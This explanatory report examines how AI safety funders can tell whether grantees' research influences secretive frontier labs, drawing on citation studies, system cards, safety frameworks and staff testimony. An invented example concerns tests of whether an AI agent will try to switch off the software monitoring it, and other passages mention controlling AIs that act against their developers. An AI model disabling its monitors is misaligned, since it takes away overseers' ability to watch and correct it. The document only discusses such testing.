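# Detecting the Hidden Influence of Safety Research inside Secretive AI Labs

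## What funders are looking for and how ideas enter a lab unrecorded

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems act against their makers' intentions. Some of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Much of it happens elsewhere, in universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Researchers outside the labs depend on funders, meaning foundations, funds, government programmes and individual donors. A grantee is a researcher or organisation that a funder has paid.

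Most grantees don't have a frontier model, so they can't make one safer themselves. They depend on uptake, which is a lab's use of an outside idea, method or finding in its research, products or rules. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant would like to know whether uptake happened, but often can't find out, because labs keep much of their work secret and ideas reach them by routes that leave no public record.

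### Who pays, and how much

Funding for AI safety work has grown quickly. Donors of all kinds gave around $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026). In 2025, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late that year) alone gave over $400 million. Most of its money comes from the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

Coefficient Giving's totals depend on which work is counted. In MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a recruitment page on the website of a training programme for safety researchers, the funder's technical team puts its 2025 grants at more than $150 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a more precise figure of $157 million across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million a year earlier. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026),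 its president reported that security work and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) brought the 2025 total to $351 million, and that the funder expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

The other funders are much smaller. The estimates below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which describes many of its numbers as best guesses from public information.

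| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |

Even the public record of who paid whom, the first link in the chain, is incomplete. Manifund points out that Coefficient Giving's public grants database leaves out its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new research organisation, Resolution.

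Governments and the labs also fund safety research. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million and has announced its first 60 grants. Anthropic is among its backers. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters of a fund for outside research, alongside several philanthropies, in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, adds that some of the large private donors probably also have much of their wealth tied to AI. A lab that helped pay for research has a reason to speak well of it, which matters when weighing evidence of influence.

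### Why a handful of companies matter so much

In 2025, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) starts from the observation that developers have so far failed to build models that reliably follow their own safety specifications. The funder also suspected that existing techniques would work less and less well as models improved. A better technique helps only once somebody applies it to a model that people use, and few organisations can do that. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published a frontier safety policy, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities would trigger which protections. Fewer companies train the strongest models.

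One changed test at one lab may matter more than a paper that hundreds of academics cite but no developer acts on. Funders have said for years that they want research to change practice. Around the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it hoped to see good ideas "actually implemented by companies, governments, and other actors".

They also have less time to check than they used to. Coefficient Giving has shortened its grant investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved one $10 million grant twelve days after the first conversation. 80,000 Hours warns would-be grantmakers that every grant is an expensive decision "made with too little information". A method for detecting uptake that takes a year and a team of interviewers will be impractical for many of these decisions.

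### What a record looks like

The easiest evidence to collect is a documentary trace, meaning a public record that links outside research to something a lab did, such as a citation or an acknowledgement. Funded work on tests of what a model can do often leaves many such traces, because labs often name the tests they ran when they release a model. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy had spent roughly $25 million on such tests, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with starting a pandemic. Outsiders can check a claim like that, at least in part, by reading what the labs publish.

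Some donors define success as documented influence. In *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), donors compiled 18 funding proposals and tried to forecast what each would achieve. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models, would count as successful if a frontier lab or a government institute documented using its tools in an official model evaluation. Passing citations did not qualify. This rule is clear and hard to game, which makes it suitable for forecasting, but a Transluce researcher who talked a lab out of using a badly flawed test over the phone would get no credit under it.

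Nobody has counted how much influence works like the phone call. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, a senior Open Philanthropy grantmaker, gave his personal view that most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks comes from dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included companies' safety policies and some lines of technical work. He funds such people, so he has a stake in the question, but he has also watched more of them at work than most outsiders have.

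### Four ways in

Private advising is the most deliberate of the unrecorded routes. Outsiders advise a lab, paid or unpaid, and nobody publishes the advice. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy and spent $11.9 million in 2025, says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that its researchers advised frontier companies on designing and carrying out their safety frameworks (also called frontier safety policies) and "provided feedback on frameworks". It also reports a growing number of requests for input, some from companies that were writing their policies at the time. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, says it advises AI companies "including Google DeepMind and Anthropic" on assessing and reducing the risks from AI agents that act against their developers. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years.

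Both statements come from the advisers, who have an incentive to impress donors. They are still decent evidence that the contact took place, since a company could easily contradict a false claim, but weak evidence of anything more. GovAI does not list the companies or the feedback, and neither statement identifies a sentence in a policy or a step in a procedure that a company changed on the organisation's advice.

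Advice can also pass in informal conversation, where nobody has asked for it and often nobody notices it. In 2025 GovAI opened a London office where it offered co-working space and hosted networking events. Funders also pick up information in shared offices. The speakers at one evening event there in November included a senior research scientist from Google DeepMind and a member of Anthropic's international policy staff. The programme for such an event is public, but the talk over drinks afterwards is private, and that is where a lab employee is most likely to hear that a method doesn't work. Some gatherings deliberately limit what can be reported. In February 2025 GovAI held a closed reception on safety frameworks in Paris under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. The guests GovAI mentions were academics and people from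 research organisations, so the reception illustrates the format but is not evidence of contact with labs. Mentoring makes conversation more regular, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that Anthropic supplies a high number of the mentors at MATS.

People also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. GovAI lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the employers of its recent fellows, and Coefficient Giving describes MATS alumni as a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies, but doesn't give a number. A lab can use a new employee's opinions about which experiments are worth running without citing a source, and the same is true of their tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot write down fully.

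People move between AI labs, funders and the organisations that test AI models. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical essay on the testing organisations, describes the head of one of them, Guidelight, who had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman is worried about independence, but a career like that also makes it very hard for someone tracing influence to say which employer an idea came from.

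The last route can begin with a public paper. A lab's researchers read it, build on it, and never publish the result. Staff accounts suggest that labs do a lot of this unpublished work. The paper may have shaped a training method or a monitoring system, but its author will find out only if somebody inside the lab mentions it.

### One idea, followed from memo to test

Suppose a grantee at a small nonprofit studies tests of whether an AI agent will try to switch off the software that monitors it, and one lab runs each test scenario once. She writes a four-page memo pointing out that a model that misbehaves in one run out of twenty will pass a single run 95% of the time. The memo adds that running the same scenario forty times would raise the chance of seeing at least one failure to about 87%.

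She emails the memo to a friend who works at the lab instead of posting it online with a date, because it describes a weakness in a test that the lab still relies on, and because the friend told her about the test in confidence. If she had copied in her funder, the funder would have a dated record of the idea. She doesn't think to do this, so the email stays in two private mailboxes.

At lunch, the friend mentions only that "someone was saying single runs miss the rare stuff" to the engineer who runs the tests, and forgets to forward the memo. The engineer tries forty runs per scenario on an older model, sees two failures and writes half a page for the team. It doesn't credit the grantee because the engineer has never heard her name. The team then changes the test, and the entry in the change log reads "40 runs per scenario, report worst". The log shows what happened and when, but it has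 no place for the source of the idea, and only employees can open it.

Three months later the lab releases a model and a public safety report, which describes the new scoring in one sentence. The sentence has no citation because there is nothing to cite, and the staff who wrote it know only that the team changed its procedure. When the grantee sends her yearly update to the funder, she doesn't know that the test changed, and her friend has asked her not to name the lab. So instead of describing the memo, she writes that she "shared feedback on evaluation design with a frontier developer".

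The funder now holds one vague line, and the public holds one sentence with no history. Everything that connects them is in the lab's files or in people's memories, so a funder who wants to know more has to ask someone. It could be an informant, a person with inside knowledge who tells a funder privately, and usually repeatedly, what is happening in a lab. Or the funder could seek a lab attestation, a statement by the lab, or by a named employee with authority, that particular outside work influenced it. (Engineers also use "attestation" for a cryptographic check on hardware or software, which is unrelated.)

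### Arrival, change and what would have happened anyway

A claim that a grant "influenced" a lab usually conflates three questions: whether the idea reached the lab, whether it changed anything there, and whether that change would have happened anyway.

In the invented case, the idea reached the lab in degraded form, and the test changed because of it. The remaining question is the counterfactual, which is what the lab would have done, and when, had the funded work not existed. If a colleague of the engineer had already planned to move to repeated runs in the next quarter, the lab would have run the same test three months later. Those three months might matter a lot if the lab released a dangerous model during them, and very little otherwise.

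Or perhaps the friend never opened the email, and the engineer worked out the problem alone. The public safety report would contain the same sentence. This is independent rediscovery, in which a lab reaches an outsider's idea on its own and an observer mistakes the resemblance for influence. It is a constant risk in a small field where people read the same papers and run into the same problems.

Funders also face the counterfactual question about their own influence. In the discussion under lukeprog's post, a commenter argued that if Open Philanthropy recommends a grant that a donor would have made anyway, it makes no sense to count the money as something Open Philanthropy influenced. The same standard is demanding when applied to grantees. If the labs use the tests that Berger described, the work has reached them and is having some effect, but his account leaves open whether OpenAI and Anthropic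 would otherwise have built equivalents themselves, and how much later.

An older case from outside AI shows that the answers can differ even when the record is unusually good. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on the danger of losing control of Soviet weapons, and the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators then introduced a law that paid for dismantling the weapons. Open Philanthropy cites this as an example of how much good the governance of a technology can do.

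The idea certainly reached the senators, because they were briefed on it at a meeting. Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect", and he recalled building a consensus among senators within three to four weeks. This is about as good as testimony of change gets. But according to an account Carter co-wrote, quoted in a footnote in the same article, the senators and their staff were already "working on a similar scheme" before the briefing. Carter stayed after the meeting to help draft the bill, so the funded work very likely affected its wording and perhaps its speed. It is much less certain whether there would have been a law without the report, and a funder who had only Nunn's remark would probably have underestimated that uncertainty.

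### How far one piece of evidence should move a funder

Evidence of influence is rarely conclusive, so a funder needs a way to say how much a given piece is worth. The likelihood ratio does this. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claimed influence is real than if it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the influence is real) ÷ P(evidence, if it is not)

To apply it, the funder states an opinion as odds and multiplies: new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

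In the memo example, the claim is that the memo made the lab change its test earlier than it otherwise would have. Before looking at any lab documents, the funder gives this a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Then the safety report comes out, with its sentence about forty runs. The funder thinks such a sentence would appear 60% of the time if the claim were true and 15% of the time if it were false, since the lab might have thought of repeated runs by itself. The sentence is therefore four times as likely if the claim is true (60 ÷ 15). Multiplying the odds by 4 makes them 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

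The result depends heavily on the second number, which enthusiasts for a grant tend to skip. If repeated runs were already becoming common across the industry, the sentence might have had a 50% chance of appearing without any memo. The ratio would then be only 1.2, and the funder's estimate should rise from 20% to about 23%.

Missing evidence also has a likelihood ratio. The safety report does not cite the memo, which is what one would expect for a private memo whether or not it influenced the lab. The chance of no citation is perhaps 98% if the influence is real and practically 100% if it isn't, so the ratio is 0.98 and the funder's 20% estimate hardly changes. If the grantee had published a paper instead, a lab that used it might not cite it 40% of the time, compared with 95% for a lab that didn't use it. The missing citation would then have a ratio of about 0.42 and should lower the funder's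 estimate from 20% to just under 10%.

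## Citations and published documents

If a lab uses a published paper without citing it, the public record doesn't show that use. How often this happens determines how much a funder can learn from citations. Nobody has measured it for AI labs, but researchers have counted the labs' safety papers, and economists have measured the gap between use and citation in other industries, mostly with data from the 1990s.

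### Counting what labs publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title. A paper counted if the company published it on its own site or the first author listed the company as an affiliation. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted best.

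Thirty-one papers were about improving the use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about interpretability, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. None were about controlling untrusted AIs, which means making a model less dangerous even if it is inclined to act against its developer's intentions.

That zero is hard to interpret. Outsiders were already working on control, and Redwood Research says it advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic on risks of this kind. The labs may have ignored the idea or used it without publishing anything. Delaney and colleagues call the omission of unpublished work a potentially significant limitation. Their first-author rule also makes influence harder to study. If a grantee led a paper with three lab employees as co-authors, it would count only if the lab also put it on its website, yet outside influence should be easiest to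 see in joint work. The figures are also out of date, since they stop in July 2024.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. A language model picked out 1,178 of them as safety and reliability papers, and only 383 of those came from the companies.

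Strauss and colleagues also counted citations, splitting the credit for each generative AI paper among its authors' institutions. The companies had 1,527 papers with 119,845 citations, while the universities had 3,578 papers with 78,858. The citations these papers received show that other researchers follow the labs' work closely, but not whose work the labs follow. Strauss and colleagues say they did not explore the interplay between the two groups, although they noticed "surprisingly little" co-authorship.

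The sample leaves out much of what a safety funder would want to see. It has no outside nonprofits, so METR and Redwood Research are missing. It also excludes system cards, the public safety reports that labs release with a model.

Even published work is hard to count. The database that Strauss and colleagues used contained no Anthropic papers, so they collected those separately, and one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations seems to be missing from their data. Delaney and colleagues had to correct an early version of their study because faulty code had excluded relevant papers. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, gathered 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, but a reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched. Another commenter thought that public data could not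 answer Finke's question at all, because labs publish so little of their work on frontier models.

Labs may also be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues saw some evidence of a decline between 2023 and 2024, particularly steep at Google DeepMind. A funder tracking citations to its grantees' work could therefore see citations fall from year to year even if the labs used as much outside work as before.

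None of these counts traces the references in lab papers back to outside research, and nobody appears to have published such a study in 2026 either. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together?*, which maps co-authorship across 200 safety papers, suggested citation analysis as a next step. The closest study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), reports that company-funded AI research has a slight preference, of about 2%, for citing other company-funded work. But it covers AI papers in general, and the preference is too small to explain much.

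A funder could trace its own influence by marking every entry by one of its grantees in the reference lists of the 80 papers, then reading the sentence that contains each citation. A sentence such as "we ran the test from this paper" is much better evidence of influence than a place in a list of ten related works. This might take one person a week or two, or less if a language model did the sorting. It would give a minimum figure for uptake and show which labs cite generously.

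### How research reached companies in other industries

In 1994, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed managers of US industrial research labs about the previous three years. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2002), in *Links and Impacts*, used the answers to study how manufacturers benefited from research by universities and government labs. That research reached manufacturers mainly through published papers and reports, public conferences and meetings, informal exchange of information, and consulting. Informal exchange and consulting usually leave nothing to cite.

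The managers also said the research helped them finish existing projects about as often as it gave them ideas for new ones. Someone who looked only for new products that came from academic research would therefore have missed a large part of the benefit.

In *Putting Patents in Context*, Agrawal and Henderson (2002) studied professors of mechanical and electrical engineering at MIT. Most of the professors estimated that patents accounted for less than 10% of the knowledge that left their labs, and a majority had never patented anything. The companies that cited MIT's papers were also generally different from those that cited its patents, so an evaluator who checked only one kind of document would have missed many of the beneficiaries. The 10% figure is an impression, since professors know whom they talked to but not always what a company did with the information.

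Roach and Cohen (2012), in *Lens or Prism?*, directly compared citations of public research with its use. They matched 676 labs from the Carnegie Mellon survey to patents that the labs' companies had applied for between 1991 and 1993, assigning a patent to a lab if at least one inventor lived within 35 miles of it. This gave them two independent measures for each lab: the manager's estimate of the share of projects that used public research, and the number of times the lab's patents cited public research, either in earlier patents or in other documents such as journal articles.

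The measures correlated much more strongly across industries than across individual labs. Across industries, the correlation between the share of projects that used public research and the share of patents that cited it was 0.87, and biotechnology ranked highest. Across labs, the correlations were between 0.14 and 0.23. After Roach and Cohen adjusted for differences between industries, the highest was 0.16, so citations explained less than 3% (0.16 squared) of the variation among labs in the same industry.

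This number is the most discouraging in the literature for funders. They might learn from citations that AI labs as a group draw on outside safety research, but they usually want to know whether a particular grant influenced a particular lab.

### Influence without citation, and citation without influence

Roach and Cohen call influence that leaves no citation an "error of omission", and a citation that reflects something other than influence an "error of commission".

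Citations most obviously missed research that reached companies through private contact. Managers who rated consulting, contract research and joint projects with academics as important also reported using more public research, but their labs' patents did not contain more citations to it. A consultant explains things face to face, and the company may keep any report she writes private.

Practical help also went unrecorded. Labs that got ideas for new projects from public research made about 21% more citations to journal articles and similar documents. Labs that used public research to complete existing projects didn't cite these documents any more than other labs did. Roach and Cohen suggest this is because a patent describes a new product but not necessarily the methods the inventors used to develop it. Similarly, if an outsider finds a bug in an AI lab's monitoring test and the lab fixes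 it, the system card will probably report the corrected score without mentioning the bug.

Some companies had no documents in which a citation could appear. In the wider survey of 1,246 labs, just over half reported using public research, and nearly a quarter of those had no patents. A study of patents would miss these labs, even though they used public research no less than the others.

Errors of commission came mostly from habit. Roach and Cohen measured each lab's general tendency to cite by counting its references to everything except public research. An increase of one standard deviation in that tendency went with 70.5% more citations to academic articles and similar documents, even though the tendency was unrelated to how much public research managers said they used. Companies have a legal motive to cite heavily, because a patent that lists plenty of earlier work is harder to challenge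 in court. Labs with more PhDs also cited more than their reported use would predict, perhaps because academics learn to cite generously. Roach and Cohen allow that PhDs may instead credit public research more accurately than other R&D employees do.

By contrast, a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's reliance on secrecy was associated with about 12% fewer citations to articles, again with no difference in reported use.

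Roach and Cohen concluded that omissions were the bigger problem. They estimated that citations alone might understate the influence of public research on industrial R&D "perhaps by half". The estimate comes from a simple model of how innovative each lab was, which they describe as illustrative. In that model, citations had roughly the same effect as the part of the managers' reports that citations did not explain. The half is therefore a share of an estimated effect on innovation, not the share of the ideas they used that companies cited.

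The managers' answers are also an imperfect standard, because a manager can forget where an idea came from, may never have known, or may want to appear well connected to universities.

### Applying this to AI labs

Much the same reasons for omissions apply to AI labs. Advice, conversation and bug fixes leave a lab with nothing to cite, as they did a chemical company in 1993. Secrecy probably matters more now, because a manufacturer has to publish an invention to patent it, while a lab can use a safety method for years without publishing anything.

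When labs do publish, however, their citations are probably more complete than those in patents. Patents cite earlier work mainly to mark the limits of a legal claim, whereas research papers are also meant to give credit. Labs also employ many people with academic habits. So most of the influence that citations miss in AI is probably missed because a lab decides not to write the paper. A study of manufacturers in the 1990s therefore doesn't justify doubling a grantee's citation count.

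Roach and Cohen also found, in a preliminary analysis, that papers written jointly by company and university researchers seemed to go along with private contact between them. This side finding may be more useful, because joint papers are public and a funder could treat one as a hint of further, private contact. The scarcity of joint papers that Strauss and colleagues noticed would then suggest that the labs have fewer close ties with universities than one might expect, though it isn't evidence about their ties with nonprofits.

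The large differences in labs' citing habits also suggest that a funder should judge a citation by the lab it comes from. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab used a grantee's published paper, and then looks for a citation. The probabilities in the table are invented, but the arithmetic is standard for likelihood ratios.

| Type of lab | Chance of a citation if it used the paper | Chance of a citation if it didn't | Funder's estimate after finding a citation | Funder's estimate after finding none |
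|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes and cites normally | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| Cites very generously | 80% | 25% | 44% | 6% |
| Publishes very little | 20% | 2% | 71% | 17% |

For the lab that publishes very little, a missing citation lowers the estimated probability of use only from 20% to 17%, which hardly justifies the search. A citation from that lab would be strong evidence of use. For the lab that cites generously, by contrast, a citation is weak evidence of use, and a missing one is more informative. These figures don't measure counterfactual influence, since a lab can use and cite a paper whose main idea it would have had anyway.

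### System cards and safety frameworks

System cards are often better evidence than papers, because a lab that names a test in its system card is reporting something it did. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what seven companies reported about testing their leading models. Anthropic described more than ten tests of whether Claude 4 Opus could help with biological or chemical weapons. They included VCT, a virology test, and part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, both built by outsiders. Anthropic also said the consulting firm Deloitte did expert red-teaming, which means trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

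A funder of one of those tests could establish in a few minutes that Anthropic had used it. The same table records no biological or chemical testing for DeepSeek's R1. This shows only that DeepSeek published no results, and it may still have looked at the tests.

Naming a test doesn't show that the result mattered. When a lab runs ten tests on one kind of risk, it might have made the same decision with nine. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and observes that the evidence most critical to a decision can stay inside the company. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, assesses how transparent and verifiable that card is compared with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. A card could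 do well by that standard and still leave out who first suggested a test.

Lists of thanks have a similar weakness. If a lab thanks twelve outsiders for comments on a draft, a funder knows that twelve people had some contact with the lab, but not whose comments it accepted. Some advisers will be missing because they asked for anonymity or because nobody remembered them. (A statement that a lab writes for a funder can be more specific, because the funder can ask about a particular change.)

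Safety frameworks are harder to trace than system cards because they resemble one another. METR found in August 2024 that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises extra protections. Similar wording is poor evidence for any single source, such as a grantee who proposed these thresholds years earlier, because it has several other possible causes. The companies could read each other's policies, and sixteen companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. European and Californian rules now refer to these documents as well.

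References in a framework can mislead too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They noted that Nvidia's framework cites a lot of outside literature but omits the risk of losing control of an AI system, a central worry in much safety research. The cited literature may not have influenced the framework, at least on that point.

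Revisions are more promising, because they have dates. If a company adds a rule two months after a grantee sent it a memo proposing that rule, the timing is some evidence of influence. If the rule was already in the earlier version, the memo can't have prompted it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a change log or a justification, so a funder shouldn't rely on the company to explain what changed, and can instead save a copy of every version at almost no cost. Comparing versions still shows only what a company wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not match a company's actions.

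### Records that surface years later

Lawsuits sometimes reveal the internal messages that a funder would most like to see. Emails that OpenAI's founders sent each other between 2015 and 2017 became public in 2024, largely because of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Such messages are valuable because people wrote them at the time, for colleagues, without trying to please a funder.

Court cases bring out documents about the matter in dispute, which is rarely where a safety idea came from. Strauss and colleagues mention nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers, as well as suits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The copyright suits are likely to produce records about training data. The suits over harm are more promising, since a plaintiff may want to show that someone had warned the company, and the warning could have come from an outside researcher.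 California's SB 53 could eventually bring out records too. According to Stelling and colleagues, the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a contested fine might bring out internal records of how the company applied it. But lawyers choose which exhibits to file, and judges can seal the most sensitive ones, so a funder who finds nothing in a court file has learned very little.

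Securities filings are less likely to help. A public company has to describe its important risks and contracts, so its filings may reveal a financial tie to an organisation that praises its safety work. But the origin of a testing procedure rarely matters enough to investors for a company to mention it.

These records come too late for most grant decisions. A funder renewing a grant this spring can't wait seven years for an exhibit. It can still use late records to check its past judgements, if it wrote those judgements down. Carter's account of the Soviet weapons law tempered Nunn's praise in this way. If a funder records today that a memo had a 50% chance of changing a lab's test, it can find out whether that estimate was too generous if the emails ever come out.

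## Staff accounts of research that labs do not publish

Citations can reveal influence only on work that labs publish, and people who have worked at the labs report that a lot of safety work is never published. The fullest collection of their accounts is a 2025 forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*. Its author, then a trainee at MATS, was confident that frontier labs keep some safety research internal but much less sure why they do so.

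The author searched for the labs' publication policies and questioned current and former employees. The post contains seven accounts, five about OpenAI and two about Anthropic. Three were already public, and the other four came from people who answered privately and anonymously. The post relies on newspaper reporting for Google DeepMind. The author admits that limited time and contacts made the search patchy, and the seven people may well be unusual among the thousands who work at these companies.

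### OpenAI

The strongest statement comes from Calvin French-Owen, who published his reflections on OpenAI in July 2025 after leaving. He wrote that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. He added that most of this work "isn't published" and that OpenAI should do more to get it out. Willison (2025) reports in *15th July 2025* that French-Owen had spent just over a year at the company while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. He could have noticed that many safety projects went unpublished, but he probably didn't know about all of them.

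By contrast, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) and that the unpublished work is usually about practical risks. Gao said they had never met pushback for publishing research that draws attention to existential risk. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met it "in a few different projects and contexts". Gao then conceded being unusually willing to ignore career incentives and having heard from trusted people that the company had probably blocked others from publishing.

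French-Owen and Gao could both be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI ran 90 safety projects on practical risks and published 30, and ran 10 on existential risk and published 8. It would then have published 38% of its safety work but 80% of its work on existential risk. A funder should therefore ask which kind of safety work a witness has in mind.

Two other former employees answered the post's author privately. One, a policy researcher, said approval to publish had become harder to get over several years, particularly for a paper that raised a problem without offering a solution. The other recalled that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. That team no longer exists. The Next Web reported in 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team's successor in February, after 16 months, and was merging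 safety into its research organisation as its head of safety left. The accounts from 2025 therefore describe an organisation that has since changed.

In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy protecting employees who raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company rules. It probably does little to help a funder trace the influence of safety research, because an employee who reveals whose idea was behind a test isn't raising such a concern.

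### Google DeepMind

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, after speaking to seven current and former scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the newspaper's account of the main changes. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing research.

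Knowing that DeepMind embargoes some papers for six months is more useful to a funder than a general impression of secrecy, because the funder can allow for a specific delay. The embargo covers commercially sensitive papers in general, so it affects a safety paper only if DeepMind regards the paper as strategic. It delays the papers it covers by at least six months, so a funder reviewing a one-year grant might find no citation to the grantee's work even though a DeepMind manuscript citing it is already finished.

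Publication rules may also affect who is available to talk about them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the data firm Zeki suggested stricter publication rules had made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. Staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere, which could instead explain the departures. But if secrecy did drive some people out, those who resented it will be overrepresented among former employees.

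Contracts also limit what staff can say. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, drawing on a Washington Post report from November 2026, describes a clause that forbids DeepMind staff to criticise the company even after they leave. Google said it doesn't plan to enforce the clause against former employees, and it has begun removing the clause from new contracts but not old ones. OpenAI had a similar problem until 2024, when it emerged that departing staff had signed lifelong non-disparagement agreements under threat of losing their equity.

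Such a clause could bias what a funder hears. A former employee can safely report that DeepMind adopted a grantee's idea, because that isn't criticism, but reporting that managers read the idea and ignored it feels riskier, even if Google would never sue.

### Anthropic

In late 2023, a prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff told the post's author that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything. In 2025, a lead researcher there said much the same, explaining that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams would often "do some calculus", weighing how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

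These two accounts are the most favourable of any lab, and both came from people who were then its employees. Most of the complaints about OpenAI came from people who had left. Some of the apparent difference between the two companies may therefore come from comparing current staff with former staff.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris said he thought some Anthropic employees hold back their views on safety research because they don't want to be seen as undercutting the company. He suspected that safety staff at some other labs can speak more frankly because fewer of their colleagues care what they say. He was talking about opinions, not publication rules, and he is an outsider to Anthropic, though he has many contacts there.

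### What nobody has counted

None of these people gave a number or explained where the unpublished ideas had come from. French-Owen's "most" could mean most projects, most working hours or most of the results worth knowing. Even an exact figure for the share of safety work a lab keeps secret would not show how much of that work was built on outside research, such as grantees' papers.

The testimony therefore makes hidden uptake plausible at all three labs, but does not show how much there is or what share of the labs' safety work it represents. A funder could not use it to scale up a citation count, because it includes no estimates like those from managers that Roach and Cohen used. *On closed-door AI safety research* ends by proposing a study of how often labs publish safety papers compared with other papers. Such a study would reveal publication trends, but not how much research the labs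 leave unpublished.

### Why labs keep safety research to themselves

The post's author suspects that mundane reasons explain most unpublished safety work. Of these, lack of time has the most support. It fits the "calculus" at Anthropic and Gao's impression that OpenAI rewards people more for getting a safety measure into a product than for writing a paper. Researchers may also see no point in writing up engineering work that relies heavily on methods other people have published. That would make uptake hard for funders to detect, because uptake usually means applying someone else's published method.

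Some results are dangerous to publish. An account of how to get past a released model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse it, and an interpretability result might show competitors how to build a more capable model. The first Anthropic researcher's answer gave the impression that the company weighs such risks. Researchers outside the labs also hold back work. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a grantee of the AI Safety Fund built a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and its release was waiting for a review of the hazards.

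But labs can also cite danger to justify withholding research for commercial reasons. Gao wrote that people at OpenAI consider it a plus when a safety project also makes models more capable. A lab with such a result has both a public-interest reason and a commercial reason to withhold it, and outsiders can't tell which was decisive.

The commercial motive is clearest at DeepMind, where one current researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing the "transformer papers," which introduced the design behind modern language models. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, from January 2026, describes companies more generally as withholding research they might once have shared. Neither source is specifically about safety.

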